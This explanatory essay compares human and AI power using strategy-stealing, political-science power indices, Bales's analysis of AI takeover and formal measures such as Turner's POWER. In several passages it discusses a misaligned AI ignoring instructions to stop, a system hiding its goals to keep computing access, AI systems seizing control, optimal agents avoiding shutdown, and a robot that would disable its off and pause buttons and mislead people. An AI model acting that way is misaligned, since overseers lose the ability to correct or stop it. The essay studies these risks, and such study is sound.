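# Comparing the power of humans and AI systems whose values and situations differ

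## What is being compared when we compare human and AI power?

Comparisons of human and AI power are part of a wider debate about who will shape the future once AI systems can do most kinds of work better than people. Power here is the ability to achieve many different goals one might have. Two countries are easier to compare because their people need roughly the same things and have roughly the same kinds of means. A human population and software running on machines lack these similarities, and they may also want very different futures.

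Much of the discussion starts from a simple case in which humans hold 99% of the world's resources and an AI system whose goals they do not share holds the other 1%. Small holdings sometimes grow into large ones, so the two sides may not shape the long-run future in the same 99-to-1 proportion, though that is the natural first guess. Someone can accept the starting figures and still expect the AI system to end up with nearly everything.

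Mark Xu's essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts with humanity holding all of the power and then giving some of it away by mistake. People hand high-level decisions to an AI system because they expect it to serve their goals, but it works towards some other goal and carries on when they tell it to stop. Xu compares this to a Ponzi scheme that won't return the investor's money. An investor who loses half her money this way still has the other half, and humans who lost half of their power could likewise still achieve half of what the future might have held. Xu counts this as a serious loss but not as an existential catastrophe (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential). It would become one only if the AI system used the power it got by accident to get the rest.

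### The terms of the case

Resources are whatever a party can use to get what it wants, such as money, land, energy, computers or weapons. To say that humans hold 99% of them, one must first convert them into a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer a good deal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, gave one rough count in Forethought's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition* (2025), while discussing the moral status of AI systems rather than their power. He cited an estimate that the installed stock of Nvidia chips came to about 4 million of the company's H100 processors, and he reckoned very roughly that one H100 has about the computing capacity of a human brain. That would make one brain-sized processor for every two thousand people or so. Measured by price or electricity use, the same chips would be a different fraction of the world's resources.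 One must also decide who holds the chips, since an AI system running on a chip does not control it if the company that owns the chip can switch it off.

The words "aligned" and "misaligned" describe what an AI system is trying to do. Paul Christiano, who formerly led the language model alignment team at the AI company OpenAI (Filan 2021), gave the usual definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018): an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. His example is an assistant who buys apples because she believes her employer likes them, when he would have preferred oranges. She is still aligned, because she is trying to do what he wants. More knowledge would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano allows that an aligned AI system could misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build a misaligned system while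 trying to build an aligned one.

A misaligned (or "unaligned") AI system pursues goals that its human overseers do not share. It may still behave well from day to day. An assistant who wanted control of the house might buy the right fruit every week to be trusted with the keys. Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and one cannot simply infer a system's motives from the objective its developers trained it on. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few would say that humans are trying to maximise it. "What the person wants" is even harder to define, because people are often unsure what they want.

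We can also compare flexible influence, Christiano's phrase for influence over the long-run future whose use can be decided later. For example, money in a trust gives flexible influence if one's grandchildren may spend it as they see fit. A stone monument also affects the grandchildren's world, but its builder has already decided how. Humans have a particular reason to care about flexible influence, since they disagree about what the far future should look like and may change their minds. Xu uses "power" in roughly this sense, which is narrower than power in general because it excludes power that affects only the near term, such as control over what happens this afternoon.

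Much of the debate depends on another of Christiano's ideas, the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy a misaligned AI system could use to shape the future, a group of humans with equal resources has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. "Stealing" here means copying, as when one café draws in commuters by opening at six and the café across the road does the same. The usual argument for the assumption is that a majority could divide itself into groups the size of the minority and have each group do what the minority does.

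The claim compares agents with different kinds of aims. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI system with a single goal, wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and does not care about keeping its options open, whereas the humans copying it do. The assumption is therefore that a good plan for reaching one fixed goal can always be turned into a good plan for gathering influence that would serve many goals. That might be true of most plans but false of a few important ones. The claim also does not cover whether humans would use their influence well, so it could hold even if they kept 99% of it and wasted it all.

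### Labour, values and the things valued

Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued, which may each involve different parties. He thinks we conflate them when we picture "humans" and "AI systems" as two teams, each working for itself, as the terms suggest. In his example, a family hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, and the parents' care for their children directs it. The parents value the children, who do none of the work.

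People can keep their influence even if they can no longer do useful work. The parents in the guard example may be hopeless at fighting off intruders, but their wishes still decide what happens at the house, provided that they can pay someone capable and that person does what they ask. It is natural to assume that influence depends on being able to work because, in ordinary life, the same person often does the labour, sets its purpose and enjoys the result, as when someone works to pay for her own food and holidays.

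Carlsmith expects that, in the limit of what technology allows, biological humans will be a poor choice for almost any job, since some machine will do it better or more cheaply. Some people reply that there will always be demand for human priests or poets, but he answers that this assumes humans will still have money to pay them. He suggests, however, that each person could have an AI assistant that earns money and provides protection on their behalf, then hands over the proceeds for them to spend on whatever they care about. As he told Forethought, good values could then still have superhuman force behind them, even though no human would do any competitive work.

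Human values can keep their power after human labour has lost its market value, but through ownership, law or politics rather than work. For example, a woman owns a bakery and bakes the bread herself. Then a machine becomes available that bakes better bread for less. Her baking is now worth very little, but she can buy the machine, sell its bread and spend the takings as she likes. She has lost her job as a baker but still decides what the bakery is for. Her employee, who owned no part of the business, has lost his wages and got nothing in exchange.

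Markets respond to people's preferences in proportion to their wealth, as Carlsmith said in the same interview, and if humans come to hold less of the wealth, an economy that works exactly as designed could leave most human needs unmet. The essay collection *Intelligence Curse* argues that AI will make non-human factors of production, such as machines and data centres, matter more than human ones, and that powerful actors will then lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. It compares this to states that live off oil or minerals and neglect their citizens because their revenue does not depend on taxing citizens' work. All of this is consistent with the statement that humans hold 99% of the world's resources, because that figure is a total and would be the same if a few hundred people owned the whole human share.

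Carlsmith calls the picture of the loyal AI assistant weird. It assumes that a person has a single, tidy set of values, and that someone can extract those values and set a machine to work on them. The assistant must also be aligned. A guard who is paid by the parents but secretly works for the burglars is as strong and alert as an honest one, but his work serves the burglars' values.

### Three questions in one

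Asking whether humans or AI systems have more power can mean asking how much power each has now, how fast each can gain more, or what each can do with it. Writers easily switch between these questions, and answering one may do little to answer the others.

The 99% and 1% describe present shares of power, but we still have to choose whether those shares include skill. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, business, military and political strategy, engineering, and persuasion. Suppose the AI system in the standard case is very good at all of these. If its skill counts towards its present share of power, the system already has more than 1%. If the 1% covers only possessions, the skill is counted later, through the rate at which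 those possessions grow. Either method works, as long as the skill is counted only once.

Growth is where a small difference can undo a large lead. Xu asks the reader to imagine an investor with $100 who accidentally gives $50 of it to a rival firm. The rival can triple its money every year, while the investor can only double hers. After one year the rival has 60% of the combined wealth, and after ten years it has more than 98%. The same rates can be tried on the standard case. If the AI system starts with 1 unit and triples it yearly, and humans start with 99 units and double them yearly, then after *n* years the AI system's share is

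3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 99 × 2ⁿ).

After five years the AI system's share is still only about 7%. It overtakes humanity in the twelfth year, and by the end of the twenty-third humans hold less than 1% of the total. Their own holdings have grown more than eight-million-fold by then, but Xu treats power as relative, so a party's influence over the long-run future depends on what the other parties are capable of. The growth rates are invented for illustration and are not forecasts. If the rates were equal, whether fast or slow, the shares would stay at 99% and 1%. The strategy-stealing assumption matters so much to the standard case because, if humans can always copy whatever makes the AI system's holdings grow, the gap in growth rates should not open up.

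A comparison of power also depends on what each party wants the power for. Xu considers a paperclip maximiser that has 10% of the power and uses all of it to make paperclips. Losing a tenth of the future is bad for humans, but the loss stops there, because paperclips don't help anyone acquire more power. A party can put its resources into growth or into what it ultimately wants, and often the same resources can't do both. Goals also differ in how much they demand. One percent of the world's resources would be far more than enough for an AI system that wanted a complete collection of postage stamps, but far too little for one that wanted to turn the planet into stamps, even though both systems would hold the same share.

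How useful a resource is also depends on its owner's needs. Humans, unlike an AI system running in a data centre, need breathable air. If the atmosphere became poisonous tomorrow, both sides might still own what they own today, but the humans could do almost nothing with their 99%.

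## What does it mean to have more power than someone who wants different things?

Political scientists were arguing about how to define power long before anyone worried about AI systems. Their definitions mostly give the same answer in simple cases, such as a general and a private, but can give different answers when two parties want different things. Suppose a beekeeper who wants flowers shares a valley with a quarry owner who wants stone. They might both get everything they want without ever speaking, or dust from the quarry might kill the flowers. Which of them has more power depends a good deal on how we define it.

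### Power over people and power to do things

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), treated power as a relation between people. A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do something that B wouldn't have done anyway. If a man on a street corner commands the traffic to keep to the right, the drivers will do so, but only because they were going to. A policeman who sends the traffic off its usual route does have power over the drivers. Dahl measured the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities,

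M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A doesn't. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his teacher threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%, so the teacher's power over his holiday reading is 0.98.

M does not depend on what A intends. Dahl imagines a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. M is then negative, and Dahl calls this negative power. So a party can have a large effect on other people without getting anything it wants. A party can also harm someone without having power over her in Dahl's sense. If the quarry owner pays the beekeeper to move her hives, he has such power over her. If his dust kills half her flowers and she carries on as before with less honey, he has harmed her more but hasn't got her to do anything.

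Dahl also required A's action to come before B's response. He describes a company president whose officers immediately obey every new policy, but each policy turns out to have come from the head of sales. The same test would apply to a minister who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts, although Dahl limited power to relations among people, including groups and states.

Dahl thought some comparisons of power have no answer. He could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town. The New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Deciding who had more power would require combining the kind of response, the number of people who gave it and how much more likely it became, and Dahl knew of no valid way to put these on a single scale. The same problem would arise in comparing an AI system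 that persuaded a hundred million people to change their brand of soap with a government that conscripted ten thousand.

Other writers start from power-to, the ability to do or achieve things oneself. The political theorist Peter Morriss called this a generic ability. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, adopts the idea and argues that power-over always involves some power-to, but power-to need not involve power-over. The ability to throw a rock twenty metres, for example, need not give someone power over anybody. Morriss also warned against the "exercise fallacy" of confusing having power with using it. Just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet, the US Congress has the power to override a veto by a two-thirds majority even if the president never vetoes anything.

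Power-to covers the quarry owner's dust, which Dahl's definition leaves out, but it makes the two neighbours' power hard to compare. He can level a hill and she can pollinate an orchard. He has more power than she does if we count only the outcomes he cares about, but less if we count only the ones she cares about.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gets round this by defining power as, roughly, whatever is useful in a particular environment to many kinds of agent with many kinds of goal. Money, land and water count because they would help both neighbours, while a healthy queen bee would help only one of them and counts for little. This definition gives us something to compare, but it leaves out means that only one side can use, which may be important when the sides are as different as humans and software. It also makes power depend on place and time, since a suitcase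 of banknotes is not much help on a desert island. For a formal version, Carlsmith refers readers to work by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues.

### Power and luck

A party can also get what it wants without having power. The political theorist Brian Barry made this point in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), which Lukes and Haglund (2005) discuss in *Power and Luck*. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Your chance of success if you try is the sum of the two. Your power depends on how much opposition you could overcome. If Mexico's interests usually match those of the United States and Costa Rica's don't, Mexico will get its way more often than Costa Rica, but only because it is luckier.

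The luckier party can be the less powerful one. Suppose a small council has seven votes, two held by Ada and one each by Ben, Cara, Dan, Eve and Finn. A motion needs four votes to pass, so staying at home has the same effect as voting against. Suppose also that the other five always agree with one another and disagree with Ada. Ben then gets the result he wants whether or not he attends, because his four allies can pass any motion he supports and Ada's two votes can't pass one he opposes. His luck is 1, the highest possible, and his decisiveness is 0. Ada loses whether or not she attends, so her luck and her decisiveness are both 0.

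But Ada has more power. The other five members can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and her votes decide the outcome when exactly two or three of them are in favour, which happens in 10 + 10 = 20 cases. Ben's vote decides the outcome only when the other members have cast exactly three votes in favour. That happens in 8 of the 32 cases, 4 where Ada and one other member vote for the motion and 4 where three members do so without her. So Ada is decisive in 62.5% of the possible cases and Ben in 25%. Voting theorists call this fraction the Banzhaf index.

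If Cara and Dan now come to share Ada's views, she wins every vote and Ben loses every vote, even though the rules and the number of votes each person holds haven't changed. Ben had been getting his way because enough other people wanted what he wanted.

Humans could be in Ben's position if AI systems made all the important decisions and happened to share human tastes. People would live well but might have no means of getting what they wanted if the systems' goals changed. Braham gives the extreme case of a slave whose wishes always match his master's. The slave is always successful, but he may be entirely powerless.

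Luck can be hard to tell from power. Keith Dowding, another political theorist, argued that some groups are "systematically lucky" because society's structure gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example was capitalists, whose interests elected governments tend to look after. He proposed that a group has power, rather than only luck, if it can respond when someone challenges its interests. Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists are not just lucky, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave. Capitalists can therefore constrain politicians just by carrying on with business. They argue that when outcomes match a group's interests year after year, we should ask what maintains the match, which is often unequal power.

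Lukes and Haglund's reply also applies to aligned AI. People who get what they want from their AI systems without any effort may look as lucky as Ben. But if they trained the systems to behave this way and could retrain them if necessary, the agreement results from their power. Dowding's test is useful here because it depends on what the humans could do if the systems stopped wanting what the humans want.

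### Should a measure of power depend on preferences?

The Banzhaf index doesn't depend on what voters want, so Ada's score would be the same if she agreed with everyone. Some economists see this as a fault. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed measuring power as the expected effect of a player's behaviour on the outcome. Their approach can account for players who pursue their preferences and anticipate one another's moves.

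In a chapter, Braham and the economist Manfred Holler reject any measure of a party's power that depends on its own preferences. They discuss a federal government that needs the consent of one of two provinces to pass a law. The government offers one province almost nothing for its support, and the province accepts because the government could otherwise go to the other province and leave it with nothing. Napel and Widgrén had concluded that both provinces are more or less powerless, but the Banzhaf index is 3/4 for the government and 1/4 for each province.

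Braham and Holler answer that a province can still refuse, even if it would be foolish to. They compare the province to Robinson Crusoe with a laptop on his island, where he can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner, so he will never watch the opera, but it would be absurd to say that he is unable to. They argue that we should therefore measure a party's power only by the moves open to it and the outcomes these lead to, and ignore how much it likes the outcomes. They concede only that if a phobia makes Crusoe psychologically incapable of choosing the opera, then it was never one of his options.

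Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what you want affects how other people treat you, and therefore which outcomes you can reach. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. How much he could buy with his oil money depended on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and engineering parts. When he changed his aims, the United States changed its response, which changed his options. They also think the exception for phobias is hard to limit. One man takes the stairs because he is terrified of lifts and another because he likes the exercise, but there are many degrees of dislike in between, and no obvious point at which taking the lift stops being an option.

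The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Braham and Holler exclude a party's own preferences from the measure of its power, but they explicitly leave open whether other people's preferences belong in it. Napel and Widgrén agree that power is not the satisfaction a party gets from an outcome, and that once we know how everyone else will behave, we can measure a party's power without referring to preferences again. Braham and Holler (2005) continued the dispute in *Power and Preferences Again*, and Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, defended their own index, which includes preferences and strategy. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) found that the traditional indices approximate voters' success well in committees whose members have unequal votes. The choice of index may therefore make little practical difference in such committees,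 where everyone influences decisions by voting, but humans and AI systems have much less similar means of influence.

On Braham and Holler's view, two AI systems with the same skills and the same access to computers have equal power, even if one wants to help people and the other wants to make paperclips. Humans who can shut down every data centre have that power even if a shutdown would ruin their economy and they would never order one.

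Napel and Widgrén's argument gives different results. If people discover that a system is misaligned, they may cut off its access to computers, whereas a system that hides the same goals may keep its access and gain more. The ability to shut down an AI system also won't do much to restrain it if the system can predict that humans would never use that ability. This approach is better for forecasting who will shape the future, because empty threats don't change much. But it requires assumptions about what the AI systems want, which is often what we are least sure of. A measure of bare ability avoids those assumptions, though it may count powers that people will never use.

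### When would powerful AI systems disempower humans?

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales applies the distinction between power-to and power-over to AI. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing. He then asks whether humans would lose power as a result, and distinguishes three ways they might.

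Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. A basketball coach's power to tell her players when to train and where to play is legitimate, because they consent to it and she uses it for their benefit. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

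Bales thinks powerful AI systems would not automatically disempower humans, because one party can gain some kinds of power without another losing any. Domination does require someone to dominate. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it would help them achieve their goals, and that kind of power is power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do many new things, and her patients will be able to do more as well. So it takes a further argument to show that AI systems with a lot of power-to would leave humans with less power.

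One argument is that AI systems would want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this works only if the systems are neither too weak nor too strong. A weak system couldn't control humans, and a very strong one might not bother, because it would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. He calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone. AI systems may pass through it as they improve, but any system able to control humans might already be too capable to need to.

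Even inside the zone, force may not be the best method. Countries often benefit from one another's labour through trade because war is expensive and they might lose. An AI system that attacked humans would risk retaliation from them, and they would have their own AI systems to help. It might do better to pay people for their work. Bales grants that economic pressure can also be a way to exercise power over people, but says the case for disempowerment then needs more argument.

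Domination need not lead to incapacitation, because an AI system could employ people on decent terms and forbid them only a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Bales worries more about systems with "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of advising on one trade within the next minute, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system that pursued the broad goal hard enough would have a reason to get as much work out of people as it could and to treat even slight interference as a threat.

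Such a system could also incapacitate people without controlling them. It might take the land, energy and materials they need to live, just as the quarry owner's dust can ruin the beekeeper even if he never gives her an order. The Goldilocks zone doesn't matter here, because the system would have a reason to take these things even if humans were neither useful nor dangerous to it. If its goals were modest, it would probably need few resources and leave plenty for everyone else. However, Bales notes that many modest systems could together take too much.

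Disenfranchisement can happen even if people live well. Bales imagines that humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The systems might leave Earth alone because they care about humans a little, or because human weapons deter an attack. People could then govern themselves and have good lives, but they would have no say in most of what happened. In terms of the strategy-stealing debate, they would have lost most of their flexible influence. Bales admits that some people would not call this disempowerment, and he leaves the question partly open.

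This outcome also depends on what the systems want. A system with narrow goals would usually have no reason to care about the shape of civilisation. Bales allows an exception if taking control were very easy, since many such systems might then agree to seize control and share the benefits.

The case for radical disempowerment relies on several other empirical claims. Some AI systems must have goals that give them a reason to seek power, and humans must be unable to shape those goals well enough to protect themselves. The systems must also be well placed to succeed, for instance because they are much more capable than humans, outnumber them, or have been voluntarily given a lot of power by them. Bales doesn't think that all these claims have to be true, or that disempowerment would be certain if they were. But he concludes that its most radical forms require extremely powerful AI systems that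 are far more capable than humans and pursue broad goals without limit. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the writers most worried about AI takeover, expect systems like this, and Bales agrees that if they are right, the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong. Writing in 2024, he considered the arguments for these assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled. He guessed that AI systems would not seek power insatiably, partly because people would act to reduce the risk.

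### Goals, time and opposition

A usable definition of power has to specify which goals count. If we measure power only by how well each party can achieve its present goals, a party with easy goals will look powerful. The beekeeper may already have all the flowers she wants, so she would look more powerful than the quarry owner, who can never have enough stone. Carlsmith's definition deals with this by considering many possible goals, but someone still has to choose which ones to include and how much weight to give them. We also have to decide which humans count. Under Bales's definition, humanity is not disenfranchised if a single human dictator controls the course of civilisation, although nearly everyone would have lost their say.

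The period matters because one party can have more power now and another more power later. In Bales's Milky Way example, humans have plenty of power over their daily lives for as long as the arrangement lasts but have lost most of their influence over the long-run future. A comparison that covered only the next ten years might miss that loss.

Finally, we need to specify what opposition the parties face. The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every way the other members might vote, including the cases in which Ada sides with Ben, although at first she never does. Napel and Widgrén would give more weight to the cases that are likely to arise. Both choices can be reasonable, but they may rank the same parties differently. An AI system could perhaps defeat any single company that tried to stop it, but not an alliance of governments with AI systems of their own. Before saying that it has more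 power than humans, we would have to specify whether those humans are acting together and whether their AI systems are on their side.

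## Can power be measured without favouring one set of goals?

One way to avoid favouring a particular goal is to ask how well a party could do at each of many goals and take the average. Carlsmith refers his readers to a formal measure of this kind, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from power in the ordinary sense. Other researchers have tried to leave goals out altogether, or to count how many goals a person can reach. All of these methods still depend on which outcomes we treat as worth having, or at least as different from one another, and when the parties are as unlike as humans and software, that choice can determine which one comes out as more powerful.

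### How to calculate POWER

Turner and colleagues represent the world as a set of states, like the positions in a board game. In each state an agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is according to one goal. The same set of states can have many reward functions, one for each goal an agent might have.

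To find an agent's POWER in some state, we pick one reward function and work out the most reward the agent could collect from there on if it always chose the best action. Later rewards count for less. We multiply a reward that arrives after *t* steps by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. We then subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, because it has no control over that. The weights on the remaining rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so dividing by this sum gives the average reward per step. Finally, we do the same for every reward function in the goal distribution D and average the results. As a formula,

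POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_R∗(s, γ) − R(s)],

where s is the state, R is a reward function from D, V_R∗(s, γ) is the best total the agent can achieve under R, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E means the average over D.

Suppose the agent's present state is worth 0.9 under some goal, γ is 0.9, and the best plan is to move to a state worth 0.6 and stay there forever. The weights on later steps add up to 9, so the total is 0.9 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.3. Subtracting the present state's 0.9 leaves 5.4, and dividing by 9 gives 0.6, which is what the agent can get on each later step by its own choice.

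Now compare two states, A and B. The agent can move from A to any of three permanent outcomes, but from B to only one. Under the goal distribution, each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. At B the agent has to take the single outcome, which is worth 1/2 on average. At A it can take the best of three. The chance that all three values fall below some number x is x³, so the largest is 3/4 on average. A therefore has a POWER of 3/4, and B has 1/2.

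But suppose all three of A's outcomes lack breathable air, and we average over human goals that require it. These goals all give A's outcomes a value of 0, so A's POWER drops to 0 while B's is still 1/2. The agent has the same moves as before, but the ranking has reversed because we averaged over different goals. An AI system running on a computer might not need air, and its POWER at A could still be 3/4.

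We could try to be fair by averaging over both kinds of goals. If a fraction q of the goals don't need air, A scores 3q/4 and B scores 1/2, so A comes out ahead only if q is more than two-thirds. But we would have to choose q ourselves. Giving humans and AI systems half the weight each would put B ahead, while giving every mind the same weight might put A ahead, since there could be far more copies of the software than people.

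If we score each party separately by its own goals, the scores depend on the units we choose. Writing all of a party's rewards in units a tenth of the size raises its POWER tenfold, although it can't do anything new. We could instead express each score as a share of what the party would get if all four outcomes were open to it. For software that doesn't need air, that maximum is 4/5 on average, so at B it has 5/8 of the maximum. A human at B has all of her maximum, because the other three outcomes are worthless to her. She looks fully powerful for the same reason as the beekeeper who already has all the flowers she wants.

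### What is true for most goals

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the choice of goal distribution. If the only goal in the distribution is to be in a certain dead end, that dead end has the highest possible POWER. They therefore look for statements that are true for most goals. To define "most", they take a goal distribution and shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way. They prove that if one state offers a copy of every option another state offers, and perhaps more, it has the higher POWER in at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other state does.

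For example, a goal might give B's outcome a value of 1 and A's three outcomes a value of 0. The 1 could go on any of the four outcomes, and three of them are A's. So A wins the vote by three to one, even though B is better for the original goal.

The result is the same if A's outcomes lack air. Three of the four shuffled versions of the human goals favour A, but in each of those three, people value only one place, and it has no air. Hardly anyone has goals like that, so counting the versions that favour A is a poor way to measure how much power a human has there. In a footnote, the paper concedes that giving each version the same weight is a choice, because some may be more likely than others in practice.

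The paper's best-known results use the same kind of vote to study which actions are best for most goals. Under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. An agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward will also usually do best to avoid any particular dead end, such as being shut down with no possibility of restarting. In Pac-Man, most reward functions would make it better to escape the ghosts than to let them end the game, although few of those reward functions resemble the game's real scoring.

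These theorems apply to agents that act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues accept that most real tasks don't meet these conditions and that trained systems rarely act optimally, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also note that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so we know more about an AI system's likely goals than the vote reflects. They conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower others. We would need to know this to compare humans with AI systems.

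An agent also won't always choose the action that brings it more POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The move to the higher-POWER state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the other. This can happen because POWER is an average over goals, and a few very good results can raise it. Suppose a coast road is worth 0.5 for each of two goals and 1 for a third, while a valley road is worth 0.6 for all three. The coast road has the higher average, about 0.67, but the valley road is better for two of the three goals. POWER measures what an agent could do across many goals, so we still need to know its actual goal to predict which road it will take.

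### Can we leave goals out?

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, whose definition doesn't mention goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the resulting states of the world. Roughly, this is how much we could learn about what the agent did by looking at what happened afterwards.

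Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later states. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If a man is in a hall with four doors that lead to four different rooms, we can tell which door he chose from the room he ends up in. His empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to tell four possibilities apart. If all four doors open onto the same corridor, his choice doesn't affect where he ends up, and his empowerment is 0. It is also 0 if a machine throws him into a random room whatever he does.

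Empowerment treats every difference between states as equally important, though it seems neutral because nobody has to list any goals. A prisoner with eight light switches in his cell can produce 2⁸ = 256 patterns of light, which gives him 8 bits of empowerment. A free woman who can travel to any of a hundred cities has only about 6.6 bits if we count just the city she ends up in. In the earlier example, A offers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits and B offers none, with or without air, so three places count as three options even if a person would suffocate in all of them. We could avoid this by treating all the airless outcomes as one state, but then we would be using human needs to decide what counts as a state. Turner and colleagues say that their measure gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment doesn't.

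### A measure of human power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham designed their measure of power for AI systems to maximise. They propose that an AI system should try to increase people's power without guessing what those people want. The measure has to cover a wide range of possible goals, but maximising it must not lead the system to do anything terrible.

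Heitzig and Potham define a goal as an event that either happens or doesn't, such as being in the garden at noon. A person's ability to achieve a goal is the probability that it happens if she tries. This solves the problem of units, because probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. It also prevents anyone from dominating the total by having unusually intense preferences. However, it loses information, since a slightly better garden and a cure for a disease would each count as one event.

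They then allow for people's mistakes. The robot assumes that a person acts partly from habit and partly by weighing up her options, in which case she tends to choose the better ones but sometimes gets it wrong. She may also have false beliefs about how other people will behave. The robot also assumes that she prepares for the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham make this assumption to give the robot a reason to commit itself, for instance by labelling its buttons and doing what the labels say. They don't claim that people really think this way. Finally, the robot uses its own information to estimate how likely she would be to succeed. A woman with a hundred unlabelled buttons has little power on this measure, even if one of them does exactly what she wants.

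Allowing for mistakes could make a large difference to a comparison between humans and AI systems. If both had the same moves and goals, they would have equal POWER, because POWER assumes that each always finds the best plan. A measure that allows for mistakes would give a lower score to whichever party makes more of them. Heitzig and Potham apply their measure only to the humans, though, so it isn't a direct measure of who has more power.

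To combine a person's goals, they raise the probability of achieving each one to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta), add up the results and take the logarithm:

W = log₂ Σ V^ζ,

where V is the probability for one goal and the sum runs over all of them. Someone who can choose between *k* goals and achieve any of them for certain has log₂ k bits, much as with empowerment. The exponent matters when success is uncertain. With ζ = 2, which they use in their experiment, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit. A person who can choose only which of two coins to toss has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 1/2 if she picks the right coin. Her sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or 0 bits. If ζ were 1, the two people would have equal power. So the measure doesn't favour one goal over another, but it does favour reliability, and that was the designers' choice.

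The list of possible goals must also be wide enough that every outcome achieves at least one of them. If each of the four outcomes in the earlier example is a goal, a person at A has about 1.6 bits even without air, and a person at B has 0. Treating the airless outcomes as a single event would give both people 0 bits, although nearly everyone would rather be at B. Heitzig and Potham's full objective would do better in a longer example, because it also counts power at later times, and people who have suffocated can't achieve anything afterwards.

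Let X be the sum inside the logarithm, which is roughly the number of options a person effectively has. When there are several people, the robot tries to minimise the total of 1/X over all of them, rather than simply adding up their bits. Suppose two people have two options each, so the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot leaves one of them with a single option, her part alone is 1, so the total will exceed 1 however many options the other person gets. The robot therefore has no reason to take away anyone's last choice for another person's benefit. Among people with many options, it will accept some trades, but taking one option from somebody requires giving at least two to an equally powerful person, or at least five to someone who already has twice as many. A world in which a few hundred people owned the whole human share would score badly.

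Heitzig and Potham worked out how such a robot would behave in several simple situations. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as it could, but their robot would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. With ζ = 2 and β = 3, this comes to about 19. In one minimal model, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, the robot also asks for confirmation twice before obeying.

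Some of its other behaviour is less reassuring. The robot might mislead people about one another's intentions if their false beliefs helped them to achieve more. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone, and in some cases it would disable its pause button too. It might also end up with more power than the humans by accident. If it does research and shares all its findings, some of the findings may be too difficult for anyone but the robot to use. The humans would then be able to do more than before but have a smaller share of the world's power.

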